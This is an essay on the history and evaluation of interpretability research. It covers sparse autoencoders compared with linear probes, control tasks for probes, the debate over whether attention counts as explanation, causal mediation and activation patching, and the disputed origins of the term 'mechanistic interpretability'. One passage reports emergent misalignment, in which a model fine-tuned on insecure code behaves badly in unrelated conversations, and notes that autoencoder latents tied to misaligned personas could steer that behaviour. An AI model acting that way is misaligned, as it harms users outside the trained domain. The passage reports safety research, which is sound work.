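Random baselines test whether an autoencoder's scores mean anything, but whether the autoencoder is worth using also depends on the alternatives. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team once had two main goals for autoencoders: scaling them to larger models and doing further basic research on them. Some early results were encouraging. In the team's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda took directions that others had used to steer GPT-2 XL and broke them down into latents. A single latent for anger worked better than the original direction, while the results for a direction about weddings were more mixed.

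In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported a harder test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses them should be less likely to depend on accidental features of its training examples. But the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which learn a weighted sum of the model's activations from labelled examples. The probes performed very well and needed little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

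Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without them did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that their findings had become "substantially more negative" than in an earlier version. Classifiers built on latents did not consistently beat the baselines, even under difficult conditions, where the researchers had hoped for an advantage. They also suspect that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is. For steering, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that even simple baselines outperform autoencoders.

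Good baselines also change the interpretation of earlier successes. In the experiment with biographies, switching off features worked well, but so did a baseline tested later, deleting gendered words from the text. The features did what their labels suggested, but the task did not require access to the inside of the model, so the result is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it first seemed.

These comparisons arguably favour the probes, since a linear probe needs labelled examples of the thing it looks for, while an autoencoder learns its latents without labels. A probe is the obvious choice for detecting a known kind of harmful prompt, because labels are available. But no one can train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of. A list of latents might reveal such a problem, as synthesized images revealed some of the planted triggers in image classifiers.

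The clearest success of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. They found latents associated with misaligned characters and could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by steering with them. Steering tests whether the latents affect the behaviour, so it provides better evidence than a description score.

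Even so, finding unknown problems is much harder to measure than classifying prompts. A few successes don't show how many problems an autoencoder misses, and the artificial data suggest that it may miss most rare features. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also found that latents did no better than neurons at locating a variable researchers had specified in advance. This again favours using autoencoders to suggest hypotheses rather than to represent known variables.

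### Practice in 2026

Researchers still study sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues devote much of their 2026 survey to autoencoders and related methods, giving practical recommendations and listing failures that include latents that never activate, duplicates, absorption and features that change between training runs. The survey also distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, whose goal is to help with particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, whose goal is a complete understanding of the model. The comparison with linear probes is strong evidence against autoencoders for the pragmatic goal. Probes are not a real alternative for the ambitious goal, because each one detects only what it was trained to detect. The more serious problem for that goal is that autoencoders fail to recover known features.

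Instability between training runs matters for both aims. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. If a latent appears in one run but not the next, its label may describe that autoencoder as much as the language model.

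The proposed remedies resemble the lessons of 2018. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with randomized models and measuring how abstract the features are. Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new design to train the three frozen versions alongside it, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. They say they are criticizing current evaluation, not rejecting autoencoders. Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the additional runs are practical at this scale, though they would take far more compute for a dictionary with millions of latents. They did not test transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on, but the same protocol could be applied to them.

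## Language-model interpretability that came from neither line

Computational linguists had been comparing trained and untrained language networks for years before researchers ran random baselines on sparse autoencoders in 2025. The linguists' comparisons are a closer precedent for those baselines than the saliency tests of 2018, and their methods owed little to image classifiers. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural models to 2016. Most of these models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which updates a vector as it reads a text word by word.

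This community grew quickly. Its BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in 2018, became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own conference track. Its members trained classifiers on hidden vectors, looked for neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax, and examined attention weights. Many of those who studied neurons also intervened on them to check their findings.

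The idea that meaning lies in directions also comes partly from research on word vectors. After word2vec popularized these vectors in 2013, researchers found that they could do arithmetic with them. Saphra and Wiegreffe see that work's influence in the steering vectors that people now add to a language model's activations.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the vector h that a language model computes for it. The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the probe learns. The simplest kind is linear:

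probabilities = softmax(A·h + b)

where the matrix A and the constants b are learned from labelled text. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the vector must contain information about the part of speech.

But the probe may have learned each word's usual tag during its own training and used the vector only to identify the word. Its accuracy would then show that the vector identifies the word, without showing that it encodes grammar.

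To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a second task that has nothing to do with language:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Relabel the text so that the word has this tag wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels.
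4. Subtract its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

For example, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a run", but the control task might label it an adjective both times. Because the label is arbitrary, the probe can predict it only by memorizing which label goes with which word.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. On the vectors from its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy on the control task means it could have learned almost any labelling. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did,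 lowering control accuracy to 80.6% with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

They also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors as input. These are the results for linear probes, in per cent:

| Source of the vectors | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
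| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe for parts of speech is nearly as accurate on a network with random weights as on the second layer. But the control task shows that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe must rely on something else there. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer has learned almost nothing about parts of speech. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman had also found that untrained networks did nearly as well as trained ones. When they gave the probes less training data, and so less opportunity to memorize, the trained networks did clearly better.

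Heap and colleagues found much the same thing in random transformers in 2025. The saliency tests of 2018 are a close parallel, since they used both random weights and random labels. Hewitt and Liang seem to have worked independently of those tests, which they do not cite, and their precedents for random models come from earlier work on language. But they credit the use of linear probes on intermediate layers partly to computer vision, naming one group there and two in language research, all working independently in 2016.

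Other linguists accepted the need for baselines but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that the best control probe is a pure memorizer, because the control task gives each word only one tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

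The paper therefore questioned the assumption that success on random labels depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this doubt, because the same linear probe scores from 65.2% to 75.7% on the control task, depending on which vectors it receives. Control accuracy reflects both how easily a probe can read word identity from a vector and how much the probe can memorize, so selectivity is a useful warning but does not measure either one separately.

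### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to offer a more direct view of the model. In the text classifiers of the time, an LSTM produced a vector hᵢ for each word, and an attention layer gave each vector a weight αᵢ. The weights added up to 1, and the classifier based its decision on the weighted average Σ αᵢ·hᵢ. Researchers displayed the weights as a heat map over the text, like a saliency map.

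"Attention is not Explanation", a 2019 paper by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, tested this practice on eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in output after deleting the word. These two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. Language research was therefore using gradients as the trusted reference a year after randomization tests had cast doubt on them in vision research.

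Jain and Wallace then looked for other attention weights that would give the same answer. They shuffled a trained model's attention weights, and later searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged. They often succeeded. An invented example with three words shows why this can be easy. Suppose the words' vectors would contribute 3, 3 and 0 to the score at full weight. The weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give a score of 2.4. A reader would name the first word as the reason for the decision from one heat map and the second word from the other.

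Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing, but not their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without retraining the parts of the model that compute them. A two-class classifier reduces a text to a single number, and the average film review in one dataset has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights will produce that number. Finding one of these sets does not show that any trained model would compute it.

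Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, limited to LSTMs and two-way classification. They first fixed all the attention weights at equal values. This hardly mattered on two datasets of news articles, where the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varied as a result. It was surprisingly stable for short film reviews but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes in a set of hospital records, so finding alternative weights for those patients is less impressive.

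They then trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. The loss for each text was

(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. This worked. On long film reviews, one adversary scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such results lend some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though less than the separate searches had suggested.

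The remaining test used the weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out important words, they should help it. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
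| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and practically tied for best on anaemia. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of reviews. Trained attention is therefore not arbitrary. But a word can be a good clue to the right label even if the LSTM did not use it, so this result is evidence about the text at least as much as about the model. An adversary with different attention is also a different model, so its existence does not show that the original model's weights misdescribe that model.

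Wiegreffe and Pinter end by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones. Attention can provide the plausible kind, but they advise caution to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". That seems fair to both sides. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several later attempts to repair attention. It also cites a blunter response from Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone worried about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already existed.

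### Patching before the circuits community

A probe may find information in a model's vectors that the model never uses, and an attention map may show a head attending to a word when this doesn't affect the answer. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, addressed this problem with a method from the statistics of cause and effect. They explain it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator between the drug and the disease. Vig and colleagues treated a language model's neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the next word.

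One of their prompts for GPT-2 is "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is about 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the researchers keep the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". The resulting proportional change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, for instance, the indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

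Activation patching is another name for setting a component to its value from another run. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit its first uses on neural networks to Vig and colleagues and to Atticus Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020. Neel Nanda, in his influential 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, instead attributed it to a paper from that year. Anyone can run a model on the same sentence with and without the patch, whereas medical researchers, as Vig and colleagues point out, can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

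They found that a relatively small number of components carried much of the effect, and that some of these amplified one another. More surprisingly for a non-linear model, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that averaging each head's indirect effect over many sentences shows which heads are most responsible for the bias. But the patched value comes from a sentence about a man, so a large effect shows that the head carries gender to the pronoun, not that it stores the association between nurses and women.

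Vig and colleagues also wrote that saliency methods usually ignore a model's internal structure but could in principle be applied to internal representations. Researchers did this a few years later with attribution patching.

### How the term got its meaning

None of this work used the name "mechanistic interpretability". Chris Olah first used it publicly in March 2020, in the Distill articles on circuits, to distinguish circuits research from saliency methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that machine learning at the time was mostly about image classification, and interpretability was mostly about saliency. More than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL (computational-linguistics) conference.

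In computer vision, the name "mechanistic interpretability" usefully distinguished a new approach from saliency methods. In 2021, Olah's group moved to language models, where researchers had never relied much on saliency and were already trying to relate behaviour to internal components. The name therefore no longer distinguished the group's approach from that of other researchers in the field. The group soon began using gradient attribution too, after which the name no longer distinguished its work from saliency either.

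According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. The other three cover any study of a model's internals, the work of one particular community, and all of interpretability. In his guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the 2022 paper to which he attributed the technique.

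Participants describe a single line of descent from vision models to language models. In his 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah went from the circuits of InceptionV1 to superposition and attention heads, and he recommended the two series of articles on circuits and a reading list by Nanda for further reading. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar history in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He describes an early era of work on vision models from 2014 to 2020, followed by the founding of Anthropic and a decision to apply the same approach to language.

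Amodei warns that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view. He traces the basic idea of superposition, in his footnotes, to a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues and to older mathematics, and he describes sparse autoencoders in the main text as an existing technique from signal processing. He credits only Olah with the ambition to understand everything a network does, which is more defensible than the claim that Olah developed the methods first.

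Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral either, since Wiegreffe took part in the attention dispute and both come from the older community. But the two histories conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about people and the other is about methods. Olah's group did bring the search for features and circuits over from vision, but language researchers had already developed probes, controls for them, and patching.

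### The same people in new laboratories

Feature visualization may count as a foundation of language-model interpretability because the people who worked on it went on to study language models. Olah co-founded Anthropic, which made interpretability a central part of its research, and Nick Cammarata went from studying curve detectors to studying neurons in GPT-2. They brought their vocabulary and research problems with them. No comparable group brought saliency maps from vision to language models, so saliency had few advocates there to present it as a forerunner.

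Institutions then amplified the effect, so that a newcomer could join the field, find a mentor and publish without meeting a computational linguist. MATS, a training programme for research on AI safety, has been a key route into the field since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023, the community published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Popular tutorials began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

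Some participants defend this kind of support openly. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue, one of them accepts substantial "industrial policy" for the field, meaning subsidies for work that seems promising but isn't yet competitive with other methods, though he or she still wants an eventual comparison with those methods. By 2025, the network was broad. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, had contributors from companies, nonprofits and universities. Several of them had earlier studied image classifiers, including David Bau, Stephen Casper and Jessica Rumbelow.

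This explanation accounts well for the field's name, its questions and the predecessors its researchers remember. It accounts less well for individual techniques, because researchers sometimes cared more about what worked on transformers than about who had invented it. Loyalty would have led Olah's group to keep optimized inputs, but in his 2023 talk he described Lexiscope, its internal tool for language models, as showing dataset examples and letting users edit a text while they watch a neuron respond. The community also took up gradient attribution, from the tradition it had defined itself against, and patching, which came from outside both traditions.

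### Old errors and new ones

Computational linguists have complained that the newcomers repeated the linguists' mistakes. In 2023, Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and others said publicly that particular results were not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the field repeating older debates over correlation and causation, and argue that many criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to sparse autoencoders.

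The criticism is strongest on baselines. By 2019, linguists knew how well an untrained network could score, and why. The newer community did not routinely compare its results with those from untrained networks, although Bricken and colleagues included a transformer with random weights in 2023.

In their reply, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with much of the field's growth and popularity. They also acknowledge that work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single heads by explaining how pairs of heads interact. Researchers from the two communities now speak at some of the same meetings, although those who identify with mechanistic interpretability still seldom attend ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP. Amodei sees the resistance as coming from the other community. He cites reports that ICML gave "seemingly pretextual grounds" for rejecting a very popular workshop,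 though he says the reports may not be true.

Mechanistic interpretability may also draw on work outside both communities. Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field already has a paradigm, with roots in computational neuroscience. Adam Shai replied that this was an unfortunate inheritance, because the computations of brains have proved very hard to study despite many years of research.

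### Too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) see a more fundamental problem than missing baselines. They argue that language models are complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

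They also argue that a large model's behaviour can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to work with, which is perhaps a paragraph. The model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, a far smaller model should have been enough. An explanation that short must leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also cite the field's record: feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset, a months-long analysis of Chinchilla that held up only partly when the task's format changed, and sparse autoencoders. They judge the returns so far to be "roughly nonexistent".

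The list is a little unfair. It counts saliency maps as a failure of mechanistic interpretability, though Olah chose that term to distance his work from them. Its claim that their output barely changed under randomization was true of guided backpropagation but not of the plain gradient. Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, but the essay's opening suggests that it did so for all mechanistic interpretability.

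The compression argument is better, but it counts only against short explanations of a whole model. A paragraph is enough to describe how an induction head completes a repeated pattern, even though it doesn't describe the rest of the network. Olah answered in 2023 that interpretability might be very hard, as biology is, but not impossible. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and Olah himself worried that features in superposition could hide behaviour that appears without warning.

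Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison. The approach also drew criticism from the older community in 2023, when Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that work by Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others on controlling models through their representations had ignored about five years of research on the same topics.
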